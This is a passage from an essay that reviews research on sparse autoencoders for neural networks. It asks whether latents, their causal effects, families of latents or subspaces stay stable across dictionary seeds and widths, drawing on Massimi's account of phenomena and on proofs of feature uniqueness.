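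Researchers who claim that an effect is stable therefore have to specify the output. Massimi can accept this, since her phenomena always belong to a domain of inquiry. But researchers should choose the output before they compare dictionaries, because almost any two effects are the same on a coarse enough output.

### Comparing effects latent by latent

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of matched latents in two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five dictionaries from different seeds, sampled 128 latents from each and paired every one with a latent in each of the other four dictionaries, by decoder direction. Li then ablated the two latents separately and compared the resulting changes in the network's whole output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$, on 500 new images:

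$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}.$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. If the output in the worked example consists of all three coordinates, the parent and the first child fail, with $\epsilon = 0.36/0.64 \approx 0.56$. The usual rule would still match them, because the cosine between their directions is 0.8.

In the middle layer of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% in a late layer of SigLIP and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a narrower dictionary. No pair passed when the second dictionary had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. Chance therefore can't explain the agreement between effects.

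Li found almost no evidence that effects agree where latents differ, which is where the candidate would be most useful. In all three settings, every pair that passed had both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7. Li also tried to reproduce the effects of poorly matched latents with weighted sums of all the latents in the other dictionary. This worked for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 poorly matched pairs in each setting. For about 99% of pairs, Li could predict the outcome without running the later layers, by checking whether the two latents added nearly the same vectors to the activations.

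In these networks, the effects of individual latents were no more stable than the latents themselves. The test was strict because it compared the output for every part of every image, but the results barely changed when Li used one summary vector per image. A more important limitation is that Li only compared dictionaries of the same width. The only hint about the effect of width comes from the late layer of DINOv2, where about 40% of pairs passed when both dictionaries had 6,144 latents and 70% passed when both had 3,072.

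Effects are also hard to compare across widths because a latent is active on many tokens and its effect differs from one to the next. Researchers usually measure the effect at the token where the latent is most active, but that token depends on the dictionary. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) examined six Gemma Scope dictionaries of three widths and found that, for any two of them, matched latents were most active on the same token only 30% to 48% of the time.

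To see how much this matters, Noël trained six dictionaries of equal width from the same starting weights, varying choices such as the learning rate and the sparsity level, so each latent had an obvious counterpart in the other five. When Noël measured effects at the tokens selected by each dictionary, disagreement between dictionaries about particular latents made up 7.6% of the variance in one language model and 11.9% in another. Using the same tokens for all six dictionaries reduced these figures to 0.0% and 2.4%.

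This is the best evidence for the candidate, though the test conditions favoured it. The dictionaries had the same starting weights, which makes dictionaries unusually alike, and the figures cover only the latents that were active on shared tokens in all six dictionaries. Those were 55% of the latents tested in one model and 35% in the other. The figures still suggest that some apparent disagreement about effects comes from measuring them in different places.

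Noël also recommends dividing each effect by the length of the vector that the ablation removes, because latents differ greatly in size. One of Noël's comparisons reversed direction after this correction. The correction can also change how a parent compares with its child. In the worked example, the two had equal effects on the first coordinate, but after the correction the parent's effect is −0.8/0.8 = −1 and the child's is −0.8/1 = −0.8.

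### Effects of many latents together

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the joint effect of many latents in a dictionary of 16,384 for one layer of GPT-2. They set a group of latents to zero, rebuilt the activations from the rest, and measured how much of the original variation the reconstruction captured. They then replaced the network's real activations with the reconstruction and measured how much worse the network predicted the next token.

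Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing stable latents, which recur in nearly every retraining, and unstable ones. Unstable latents are active less often, on about 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. At those rates, the removed unstable latents were active about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable ones. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both reconstruction and prediction.

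The damage to reconstruction is not very surprising, because training minimises reconstruction error and every run should find the directions that reduce it most. The damage to prediction is more informative, because the autoencoder isn't trained on next-token loss. It helps explain why dictionaries that differ in many latents can still affect the output similarly, since the latents that differ contribute little. But Gerasimov and colleagues did not compare the effects of matched latents, so the experiment can't show that a stable latent has the same effect in every dictionary.

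Jedryszek and Crook found that stability and control can improve together. When they added a penalty on the autoencoder's weights while training dictionaries for Pythia-70M, the surviving latents recurred more often across seeds. They also steered the model with single latents and had another language model judge whether the text moved towards each latent's description. With the penalty, the success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, though most attempts still failed. However, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive, so the improvement may come mostly from the smaller dictionary, as Jedryszek and Crook suspect.

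Dictionaries with different latents can also work about equally well. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on activations from 5 million to 500 million tokens. Reconstructions from the dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as those from the dictionaries trained on 500 million. Scores also hardly changed on a test of whether ablating the latents for one class leaves other classes unaffected. Yet with one autoencoder design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2.2% of the latents learned from 5 million tokens, and 29% of those learned from 50 million, had a strict match in the dictionary trained on 500 million.

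Ghosh and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to distinguish function from latents. They prove that training on a large enough sample of the data will yield the same latents as training on all of it, but they have to assume *identifiability*, meaning that every optimal dictionary contains the same latents. More data can't make this assumption true, because if two quite different dictionaries are equally good, training may end at either one.

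The study gives strong reason not to infer shared latents from shared function. It is less of a problem for the candidate, which allows units to change while effects stay the same. But the results that held steady were scores for whole dictionaries, and two dictionaries can get the same score without revealing the same dependency between a particular part of the activations and a particular output.

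### Random directions have effects too

Pushing a network's activations far enough in almost any direction will change its output, so showing that a latent affects the output is not enough to show that it is a unit of the network.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with dictionaries that could learn very little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues gave every latent a random decoder direction and let training move it only slightly, keeping its cosine with the starting direction at 0.8 or more. They then tried edits like moving Paris to Japan, using a trained filter to choose which latents' activations to copy. A good edit changes the country but leaves other facts alone, such as the language Parisians speak. The nearly random dictionaries scored 0.73, and ordinary ones scored 0.72.

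The description "nearly random" needs some care, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 times as long as the whole. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Learned directions help with editing, but much less than one might expect if editing required the network's own features.

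A defender of the candidate can reply that it concerns *specific* effects, which are much harder to reproduce by accident. All the latents Li shuffled affected the output, but none of the 4,608 mismatched pairs had similar enough effects to pass. The reply is sound, but it requires more of experiments, which have to compare effects with each other and not just with zero.

*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) describes steering a network for astronomical images with latents from 15 dictionaries, all at the same strength. Every dictionary did better than a random direction, but only two did better than the difference between two groups' average activations, which can be computed without a dictionary. Even with the same width and sparsity level, results varied by up to 18.4 points between seeds.

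### Effects of what a dictionary leaves out

No dictionary reconstructs activations perfectly, and the network may use what the reconstruction leaves out. In the worked example, the narrow dictionary reconstructs (0.8, 0.6, 0) as (0.8, 0, 0) and leaves out (0, 0.6, 0). Suppose a researcher ablates the parent and then passes the reconstruction to the rest of the network in place of the original vector. The second coordinate falls from 0.6 to 0, and the effect of this reconstruction error looks like an effect of the parent.

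Researchers can avoid this mistake by subtracting only the latent's contribution from the original vector, as Li, Noël, and Liu and Deng did. The error then stays in place and affects both runs equally. Gerasimov and colleagues used reconstructions, but both groups of latents came from the same dictionary and shared the same error, so their comparison is still fair.

Even with subtraction, no ablation in the narrow dictionary can reveal what the second coordinate does. If an effect appears only in wide dictionaries, its cause may lie in the narrow dictionaries' reconstruction error, so the effect's absence from the narrow ones is poor evidence that it is an artefact of width.

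### Activations that never occur naturally

Strong steering can produce activation vectors unlike any from real inputs, and the network may respond to them in ways it otherwise never would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that patching can do the same. For instance, suppose real inputs only produce vectors of length at most 1. Both (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are within this limit, but copying the second coordinate of (0.1, 0.9) into (0.9, 0.1) gives (0.9, 0.9), which has a length of about 1.27.

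Ablation is a milder intervention because it only removes something that was present and has no strength to set, but it can still produce vectors that never occur naturally. If the only natural vectors in the worked example are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), ablating the parent from the first leaves (0, 0.6, 0), which is not one of them.

Researchers can partly manage this problem by using weaker interventions and checking the results. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, measures how far a patched activation lies from the normal range and flags it if it is too far out. If the patch also has a large effect, the library classifies that effect as probably spurious. How a network would respond to an unnatural vector is still a fact about the network, and Massimi's phenomena include what could happen as well as what does. But evidence about that response is not automatically evidence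 about how the network processes ordinary text.

### Why effects underdetermine units

Even if researchers solved all these practical problems and measured every effect correctly, they might not be able to work out the network's units.

Part of the difficulty is that different directions can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show this for small interventions, where adding $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ to the activations changes the output by approximately $\alpha J\mathbf{v}$. The matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each coordinate. If there is a vector $\mathbf{v}_0$ with $J\mathbf{v}_0 = 0$, then

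$$J(\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{v}_0) = J\mathbf{v},$$

so the output can't distinguish $\mathbf{v}$ from $\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{v}_0$. For an output that reads only the first coordinate, $J$ is (1, 0, 0), and $\mathbf{v}_0$ can be any multiple of (0, 1, 0). Steering along the parent's direction, (1, 0, 0), then has the same effect as steering along (1, 0.75, 0), which is the first child's direction made slightly longer.

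Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on two language models, using steering vectors for traits such as formality and politeness. Adding random perpendicular vectors to these barely changed how strongly the text showed each trait. This is fairly weak evidence, because the random vectors had length 1 and would have mattered little if the steering vectors were much longer. In one case, two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had similar effects on sentiment, but this may only mean that neither had much effect.

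The argument is also weaker for detailed outputs. These models assign a score to each of more than 100,000 tokens, and perhaps no direction leaves every score unchanged on every input. In the worked example, researchers can easily tell the parent from the child using an output that depends on both coordinates. Measuring more outputs on more inputs therefore shrinks the set of directions that researchers can't tell apart.

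Even complete knowledge of effects would leave open which features the network has. In the earlier blue-square example, two dictionaries could reconstruct the same vector perfectly, one with an activation of 1.3 for "blue" and the other with 0.1. The two reconstructions would have the same effect on every output, but ablating "blue" subtracts (1.3, 0) in one dictionary and (0.1, 0) in the other. Both subtractions are real interventions, and a researcher could predict the result of each perfectly without knowing which one removed the network's own feature for blue, or whether the network has one.

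Someone could also require, for example, that a true unit have the same effect in every context, or that changing it leave unrelated facts unchanged. Such requirements are reasonable and may favour some dictionaries over others, but they are criteria for choosing units and don't follow from the effects alone. Realists about phenomena can accept this, because the output depends on the activations in the same way under either description of the blue square.

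Many practical uses don't require a choice of units either. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), editing a particular piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements, but for steering it may be enough to find the subspace in which several related concepts lie.

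## Families of latents and subspaces as the stable phenomenon

If steering needs only the subspace in which several related concepts lie, perhaps that subspace stays the same when the dictionary changes. A subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a line or a plane. A set of latents *spans* the subspace consisting of all weighted sums of their decoder directions, and quite different sets can span the same subspace.

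A looser version of this third candidate is the *family*, a group of latents with similar directions or activations. In both versions, individual latents can appear or disappear while the group, or the region it spans, recurs. The base64 latents fit this description, since those from all three widths lay close to one another.

### Swapping groups of latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed *stitching*, a method for finding which latents in two dictionaries capture the same information. A dictionary's reconstruction is a sum with one term for each active latent, so researchers can move terms from one dictionary to another and check whether the reconstruction improves.

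They first add a single latent from the wider dictionary to the narrower one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the narrower dictionary lacked, and they call it a *novel latent*. If the error rises, the narrower dictionary already had that information and the combined one now contains it twice. They call this a *reconstruction latent*.

Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the latents by their cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the narrow dictionary. In GPT-2 Small, latents with a similarity below about 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and those with a higher similarity tended to increase it. In Gemma 2 2B, where they compared dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the threshold was about 0.4.

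The reconstruction latents then have to replace latents in the narrow dictionary. To decide which ones, Leask and colleagues link each narrow latent to every wide latent whose cosine similarity with it is above the threshold. Latents linked directly or through a chain of others form a group. For each group, they remove the narrow latents and insert the wide ones. In ordinary feature splitting, a group has one narrow latent and several wide ones, but some groups have several of each.

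Leask and colleagues compared their two narrowest GPT-2 dictionaries, which have 768 and 1,536 latents. In the wider one, 657 latents had no match in the narrower one, and adding them all to the narrower dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One of these latents was for "make sure". On text where it was active, the narrower dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the wider dictionary's was only 0.29 higher. By adding unmatched latents and then swapping groups of latents, Leask and colleagues moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288, through three intermediate widths. The method also worked on their pair of Gemma dictionaries.

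This is fairly good evidence that groups of latents in different dictionaries have similar functions. How similar is less clear, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of the swaps. According to the main text, they lower the error on average, but according to an appendix, they generally raise it, though almost always with fewer active latents. The novel latents are less of a problem for the candidate, because they mean only that a narrow dictionary lacks some families altogether.

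### Where one family ends and another begins

The example of colours and shapes also shows a difficulty with families. Suppose the narrow dictionary has six latents with perpendicular directions, three for colours and three for shapes, and the wide dictionary has nine, each combining one colour with one shape.

A "blue square" latent that mixes the two properties equally has a cosine of about 0.707 with each, so a threshold of 0.7 links it to both "blue" and "square". The other combinations link to their own components in the same way, and because they share components, all 15 latents end up in one family. A threshold of 0.71 removes every link. The nine combinations then count as novel, although they contain nothing that the six simple latents lack.

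The result also depends on how strongly the network represents each property. The next table compares the equal mixture with one where shape is stronger, as in the earlier blue-square example.

| Threshold | Equal mixture (cosines 0.71 and 0.71) | Shape stronger (cosines 0.6 and 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | one family of 15 | one family of 15 |
| 0.7 | one family of 15 | three families of 4, one for each shape, and three separate colours |
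| 0.75 | no links | three families of 4, one for each shape, and three separate colours |
| 0.9 | no links | no links |

The "blue square" latent belongs to both the blue family and the square family. Such overlap is harmless in everyday classification, but stitching can swap each latent only once, so it has to merge the two families into a single group.

Families can keep growing in this way. Two links, through "blue square", can join perpendicular latents such as "blue" and "square", and a longer chain can join latents that point in opposite directions. The problem also arises in practice, since Leask and colleagues found latents in their wider GPT-2 dictionaries that resembled several latents in narrower ones. A researcher could prevent chaining by requiring every pair in a family to be similar, but would then have to decide whether "blue square" goes with "blue" or with "square".

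Leask and colleagues had a reason for each threshold, which they based on whether adding latents helped or hurt the reconstruction, and that could well differ between models. But while we can use this test to judge whether a latent adds information, we can't use it to decide where the latent's family ends.

### Are families natural kinds?

Perhaps families of latents don't need sharp boundaries. Massimi argues that natural kinds, such as the electron or a species of plant, don't have fixed boundaries either. She treats each kind as an open-ended grouping of modally robust phenomena. For the electron, these include the electrolysis of water, the bending of cathode rays and black-body radiation.

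Not every grouping qualifies. Eighteenth-century natural philosophers attributed the repulsion between bodies, the calcination of heated metals and the formation of the planets to an "ether". Massimi accepts that each case involved lawlike dependencies, but no genuine inference led from one case to another, and the ether turned out to be what she calls an empty kind.

Families resemble her kinds in some ways. They are open-ended, since a wider dictionary can always add members, and no single latent has to be the essence of the family. Some latents resemble the ether, such as the one that Peng and colleagues found for both electrical transformers and Transformers toys.

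The comparison fails because the members of a family are latents, and latents are not modally robust phenomena. Cathode rays bent in magnetic fields regardless of how physicists understood the electron, so the phenomenon could stay the same while its grouping changed. A family, by contrast, is supposed to be a stable grouping whose members change from one dictionary to the next, and Massimi's account gives no reason to expect such a grouping.

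Feature splitting also differs from what Massimi calls fine-graining. Her example is *Gymnopodium floribundum*, a common plant in the Yucatán peninsula. Plant morphologists describe its reproductive organs, while local beekeepers know when its nectar peaks. Each community can study some of the phenomena in more detail without changing which ones belong to the kind. When a base64 latent splits, the description also becomes more detailed, but new members replace the old one.

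A closer parallel would group phenomena instead of latents. For example, a network might respond similarly to all base64 strings, and removing one part of its activations might make it less likely to continue such strings. If researchers could infer one of these facts from the other, the two might belong to a kind in Massimi's sense. The latents would then be evidence for the members of the kind, not members themselves.

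### Subspaces that recur when latents do not

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether subspaces recur across their GPT-2 dictionaries by looking at the unstable latents, which rarely recur individually. They found the subspace that best fitted the directions of these latents in one dictionary. That subspace captured nearly as much of the unstable directions in another dictionary as it did in the first.

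They also trained a classifier to recognise a dictionary's unstable latents from their directions alone. The classifier worked about as well on dictionaries from other seeds. The individual unstable latents differ from seed to seed, but they fall in much the same region.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each dictionary uses a different basis for this region, a different set of directions from which to build the region's vectors. In the blue-square example, "blue" and "square" formed one basis for the plane, and "blue" and "blue square" formed another.

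To check that this could make latents unstable, they built an artificial data set with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. For the 20 features in the plane, the reappearance probability was only about 0.25, yet the subspaces spanned by the corresponding latents were more alike than chance would explain.

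The artificial data show that the explanation is possible, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that every unstable latent in a real network arises this way. Even when dictionaries agree only on a subspace, that subspace may contain particular features. The plane in the artificial data contained 20 features put there by the researchers, who could partly recover them using the reconstruction errors and their knowledge of how many features to look for.

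In GPT-2, the region is also very large. Gerasimov and colleagues measured its *effective rank*, roughly the number of dimensions over which a set of directions is spread. The effective rank of unstable latents was 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable ones. Even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture, on average, 60% of any direction's squared length.

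A region of 450 to 500 dimensions can't correspond to anything as specific as base64. It probably contains many unrelated things, including many spelling patterns, since 39% of the automatic explanations for unstable latents mentioned a "substring", against 11% for stable ones. The test also varied only the seed. It provides some evidence that some regions recur, but little evidence about small regions or different widths.

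### Concepts that form curves

Researchers find much smaller subspaces when they start from a particular concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B's activations for texts that differed mainly in one respect, such as the day of the week, a temperature or a colour. The days lay around a loop, and the other concepts also formed smooth shapes in a few dimensions, which researchers call *manifolds*. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved the activations from the centre of those for "Wednesday" to the centre of those for "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly.

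This is a better candidate for a phenomenon than a region full of unstable latents. The day mentioned in a text determines a position on the loop, and the position affects the output. Both dependencies are lawlike, and the researchers found them without a dictionary.

A dictionary can represent such a curve in several ways. Bhalla and colleagues call it *capture* when a few latents act as coordinates for the whole curve, *shattering* when each latent covers its own stretch, and *dilution*, which falls between the two, when many latents cover overlapping stretches. They trained dictionaries of five designs on Llama, at various widths and sparsity levels, and these mostly diluted the curves. On the curve for calendar years, some latents tracked the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes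 a temperature curve with a latent for cold weather at one end and another for extreme heat at the other.

Many coverings of a curve work about equally well, so different seeds can produce different latents for the same concept. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as an explanation for unstable dictionaries.

Cosine similarity can work badly in such a case, as an invented example shows. Suppose the days of the week lie evenly around a circle, with Monday at 0°, Tuesday at about 51° and so on. A narrow dictionary covers the circle with three latents, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and a wide one has a latent for each day.

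At a threshold of 0.7, the Monday latent matches the first narrow latent, Wednesday and Thursday match the second, and Friday and Saturday match the third. Tuesday and Sunday match none of the three, so stitching would count them as novel. At 0.4, both join Monday's family, and at 0.3, all ten latents form one family. But the three narrow latents and the seven wide ones span the same plane, whatever the threshold.

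Bhalla and colleagues found the same weakness in a real dictionary. They took three latents each for colours, days and temperatures and tested whether five measures of similarity could separate the three groups. Decoder cosine failed. Two measures based on when latents are active worked best, one of them an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to study magnets. With $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if not, the model gives each pattern of activity a probability

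$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often a latent is active overall, and $J_{ij}$ for how two latents affect each other's chances of being active, given the state of the other latents. A strongly *negative* $J_{ij}$ can also indicate that two latents belong to the same family. For example, if each latent covers a single day, those for Monday and Tuesday will rarely be active together.

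The test involved only nine latents, but its result is to be expected more generally, because latents that serve as coordinates for a curve may be perpendicular, and latents for distant stretches of the curve may point in quite different directions. The Ising model also found families without labelled examples, including one that nobody had been looking for, for imprecision in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still regard such grouping as an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing. Families identified from the latents' activity also depend on the text used to measure that activity.

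### Dictionaries made of blocks

Researchers can build groups of latents into the dictionary instead of grouping latents after training. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) does this with *block-sparse featurizers*, in which each unit is a block of several directions. On each input, two of the paper's three designs keep only the $k$ blocks with the longest activation vectors, and an active block can combine its directions in any mixture.

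If $D_g$ is the matrix of a block's directions and $z_g$ its list of activations, the block contributes $z_g D_g$ to the reconstruction. For any rotation $Q$,

$$z_g D_g = (z_g Q^{\top})(Q D_g),$$

so rotating the directions and adjusting the activations to match changes neither the contribution nor its length. No set of directions within the block is special, and Fel and colleagues conclude that the unit is the subspace itself. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar design, and its authors prove that, under their assumptions, training with unlimited data would recover the subspace of a feature in one block.

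Fel and colleagues choose the block size that describes activations in the fewest bits. If a dictionary has 256 blocks of three directions, with four blocks active at a time, specifying the active blocks takes $\log_2\binom{256}{4}$, or about 27 bits. Specifying 12 active latents out of 768 separate ones takes about 86 bits. The saving is worthwhile only if the directions in a block belong together, because otherwise the description needs more activations or leaves more error. For the image network DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

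Fel and colleagues' best example is how InceptionV1 represents curves in images. Earlier researchers had found neurons that each detect curves at certain orientations, and sparse autoencoders had produced latents that did the same. But a single block was active for curves at every orientation and represented them as one loop. Fel and colleagues infer that the many curve latents are an artifact of the autoencoder.

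That may be true of the latents, but the network's own neurons also divide up the orientations, without any autoencoder involved. The block therefore doesn't show that the loop is the network's real unit and the narrower detectors are not. It does provide a third method of detecting that InceptionV1 represents a curve's orientation. Since one of the other methods examines neurons directly, the agreement between methods is good evidence that the network represents orientation.

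Features can still split when a dictionary uses blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested blocks on artificial data with 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved. Results were fairly consistent across ten seeds, but some features split between two blocks. This happened with 128, 256 and 512 blocks, so having exactly one block per feature did not prevent it. The two halves were usually almost perpendicular, so a comparison of directions would not put them in the same family. Some blocks also merged up to three straight features.

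In real image networks, Jerpelea and Ananthram found most features spread over several blocks. Their new rule for choosing active blocks raised the share of well-recovered curves in their artificial data from 77% to 90%. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), which uses marked objects in images to guide training, reports that selected groups from several other methods responded to marked regions that seem unrelated.

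Fel and colleagues treat blocks as a hypothesis about how networks represent things, and they suspect that blocks would suit language less well than images. Their best block size also fell slightly as the dictionary widened, so the choice of width still somewhat influences the units, even when the units are subspaces.

### How large a subspace?

Subspaces avoid some of the problems with families. In the days example, changing the similarity threshold rearranged the families but did not change the plane. In the example of colours and shapes, the subspaces nearly agree. The six simple latents span a six-dimensional space, and the nine combinations span a five-dimensional subspace of the same space. The missing dimension matters only when the balance between colour and shape varies. For instance, no weighted sum of the combinations gives "blue" without any shape.

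The boundary problem arises again in deciding which subspaces to count. Colours and shapes could be two three-dimensional subspaces or one six-dimensional subspace, and the latents' directions alone don't determine which. Any two subspaces span a larger one, and larger subspaces are easier to recover but less informative about the network. At the extreme, GPT-2's whole 768-dimensional activation space recurs in every dictionary, because each dictionary describes vectors in that space.

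A subspace therefore needs to do more than recur to count as a stable phenomenon. A useful claim would be that the model's activations on texts about days of the week vary within a particular plane, and that moving them around the plane changes which day the model predicts. This claim could fail if the activations needed many more dimensions, if another dictionary missed the plane, or if moving within it had no effect. But much of the claim is about the class of inputs and the effect on outputs, so the subspace is a stable phenomenon only in combination with the other two candidates.

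## How many individual latents recur when the dictionary changes

If most latents were stable, it would matter less whether something stable lies behind them. Peng and colleagues argue that many are stable, and they derive this from a theory on which networks have a fixed set of features. But when other researchers retrained dictionaries with only the random seed changed, in some cases more than half of the latents did not recur. These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because almost every study tests recurrence differently.

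### Why atomic features would be unique

Peng and colleagues turn the linear representation hypothesis, $f(x) = Az(x)$, into a precise postulate. A network has $M$ atomic features, whose directions all have length 1. On each input, none of the strengths in $z(x)$ is negative and at most $K$ are above zero. The directions must also satisfy

$$\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every list $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries.

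Under this condition, an activation vector determines which atoms are present and how strongly. Suppose two lists of strengths, each with at most $K$ nonzero entries, gave the same activation vector. Their difference would have at most $2K$ nonzero entries, and $A$ would map it to zero. The condition stops features from cancelling out in this way, so the difference must be zero and the lists identical.

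The uniqueness theorem needs one more assumption, which Peng and colleagues call richness. For every set of $K$ atoms, the inputs that combine exactly those atoms must vary enough in the atoms' strengths that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. If $K = 2$, for example, the vectors for blue squares must spread over a plane rather than lie along a few lines.

Suppose another dictionary also satisfies the $\gamma$ condition and reproduces every activation vector exactly. According to the theorem, it must allow at least $K$ active directions per input. If it has the same $M$ and $K$ as the atomic dictionary, the two are identical except perhaps for the order of their directions. If it has fewer than $M$ directions, it must use at least $2K$ of them at once on some inputs.

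The case of $K = 2$ shows why. The vectors for blue squares fill out a plane, and each must be a combination of two of the rival's directions. A pair of directions that doesn't span this plane covers at most a line within it, and finitely many lines can't cover a plane, so some pair must span the plane of "blue" and "square". By the same argument, another pair must span the plane of "blue" and "circle". These planes meet along the line of "blue". Under the $\gamma$ condition, two pairs with no direction in common would span planes that meet only at the origin, so the pairs must share a direction, and that direction must be "blue".

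The proof for smaller rivals is more combinatorial. It links each atom to the rival directions needed to rebuild it, then shows that if the rival never needs $2K$ directions at once, every atom can be matched to a different rival direction. The rival then has at least $M$ directions, so it isn't smaller. A related theorem shows that, for almost every choice of atoms, a smaller rival must use far more directions at once. In a 3,072-dimensional space, for example, an exact rival with 10% fewer directions would need more than 300 of them at once on some inputs.

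Peng and colleagues also supply computer-checked versions of their theoretical results. Whether networks satisfy the postulate remains open, and they acknowledge that a reader could doubt the postulate because it leads to such a strong conclusion. The theorem covers only exact descriptions, but every real sparse autoencoder leaves some error, which allowed the "blue square" latent in the earlier example.

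### The recovery principle

A second theorem, the recovery principle, applies to dictionaries that are too narrow and only approximately right. It guarantees that a dictionary of width $m$ recovers atom $i$ if $p_i \ge C\,T(m)$, where $p_i$ is the atom's frequency and $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all atoms outside the $m$ most common.

An atom is recovered if the dictionary has a latent that points in nearly the same direction as the atom and, above some threshold, is active on nearly the same inputs. The constant $C$ depends on how close the match must be, but not on the width.

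The theorem requires a nearly optimal dictionary with the right sparsity level, $K$, and exactly $K$ atoms must appear in every input. The atoms' strengths must vary over their whole range, without bunching up or leaving gaps. For any two atoms, each must appear reasonably often without the other.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the last assumption with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word keeps descriptions short until the person needs to describe a tree on its own, which takes a second word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would then have been just as short. If trees and sidewalks always appeared together, there would be no reason to prefer separate words.

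The proof starts from a dictionary that copies the $m$ most common atoms. This dictionary makes errors only on inputs that contain a rarer atom, so its average error is at most $K\,T(m)$. A nearly optimal dictionary can't do much worse. If the frequency of atom $i$ is much larger than this error, the dictionary must reconstruct most inputs containing that atom accurately.

Those inputs include many different combinations of $K$ atoms. For each combination, the dictionary could use different sets of latents for different strengths. The $\gamma$ condition limits such switching because it prevents similar inputs from needing very different latents. One set of $K$ latents must therefore span nearly the same subspace as the $K$ atoms. Comparing the subspaces for different combinations isolates atom $i$, much as comparing the two planes isolated "blue".

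The common atoms that a narrow dictionary recovers should therefore also appear in every wider one, and dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both sets of texts. We can't use the theorem to predict how many latents should recur, because nobody knows $C$ or the atoms' frequencies. Only a near absence of recurring latents would have clearly counted against it.

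### Persistence across widths

To test the first prediction, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on about 90 million vectors from each of two embedding models, Google's Gemini and Nvidia's Nemotron. They allowed 32 active latents at widths up to 4,096, 64 at larger widths up to 32,768, and 128 at the two largest widths. They counted a latent as persistent if one-to-one matching paired it with a latent in every wider dictionary at a decoder cosine of at least 0.7.

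| Width | Active latents | Wider dictionaries | Persistent (Gemini) | Persistent (Nemotron) | Matched after one retraining at the same width (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a match at every larger width up to 131,072. When Peng and colleagues compared activations instead of directions, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7, the share with a match was 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. When they allowed the 4,096-latent dictionary 128 active latents, the share matched by direction fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron. The result depends somewhat on the sparsity level but mostly holds.

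The last column helps separate the effect of width from that of the seed. At width 4,096, 13% of the Gemini latents are lost when only the seed changes, while 27% fail to persist across widths, so width seems to matter. At 32,768, the figures are 45.5% and 51.5%, so most failures there may have little to do with width.

Persistent latents also tend to be common, as the theory predicts. Suppose we pick one persistent and one non-persistent latent at random from a dictionary of 16,384 to 65,536 latents. The persistent one is strongly active on more texts than the other about 80% of the time for Gemini and 82% to 92% of the time for Nemotron. The association is weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

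The figure of 70% describes dictionaries that are small relative to the dimensions of the models' vectors. Gemini's vectors have 3,072 dimensions and Nemotron's have 4,096, so a dictionary of 4,096 latents is barely overcomplete for Gemini and not overcomplete for Nemotron. The 2,974 persistent Gemini latents from this dictionary correspond to only about 2% of the latents in the widest dictionary, and the 15,881 from the dictionary of 32,768 correspond to only 12%. The test therefore does not cover most latents in the widest dictionary.

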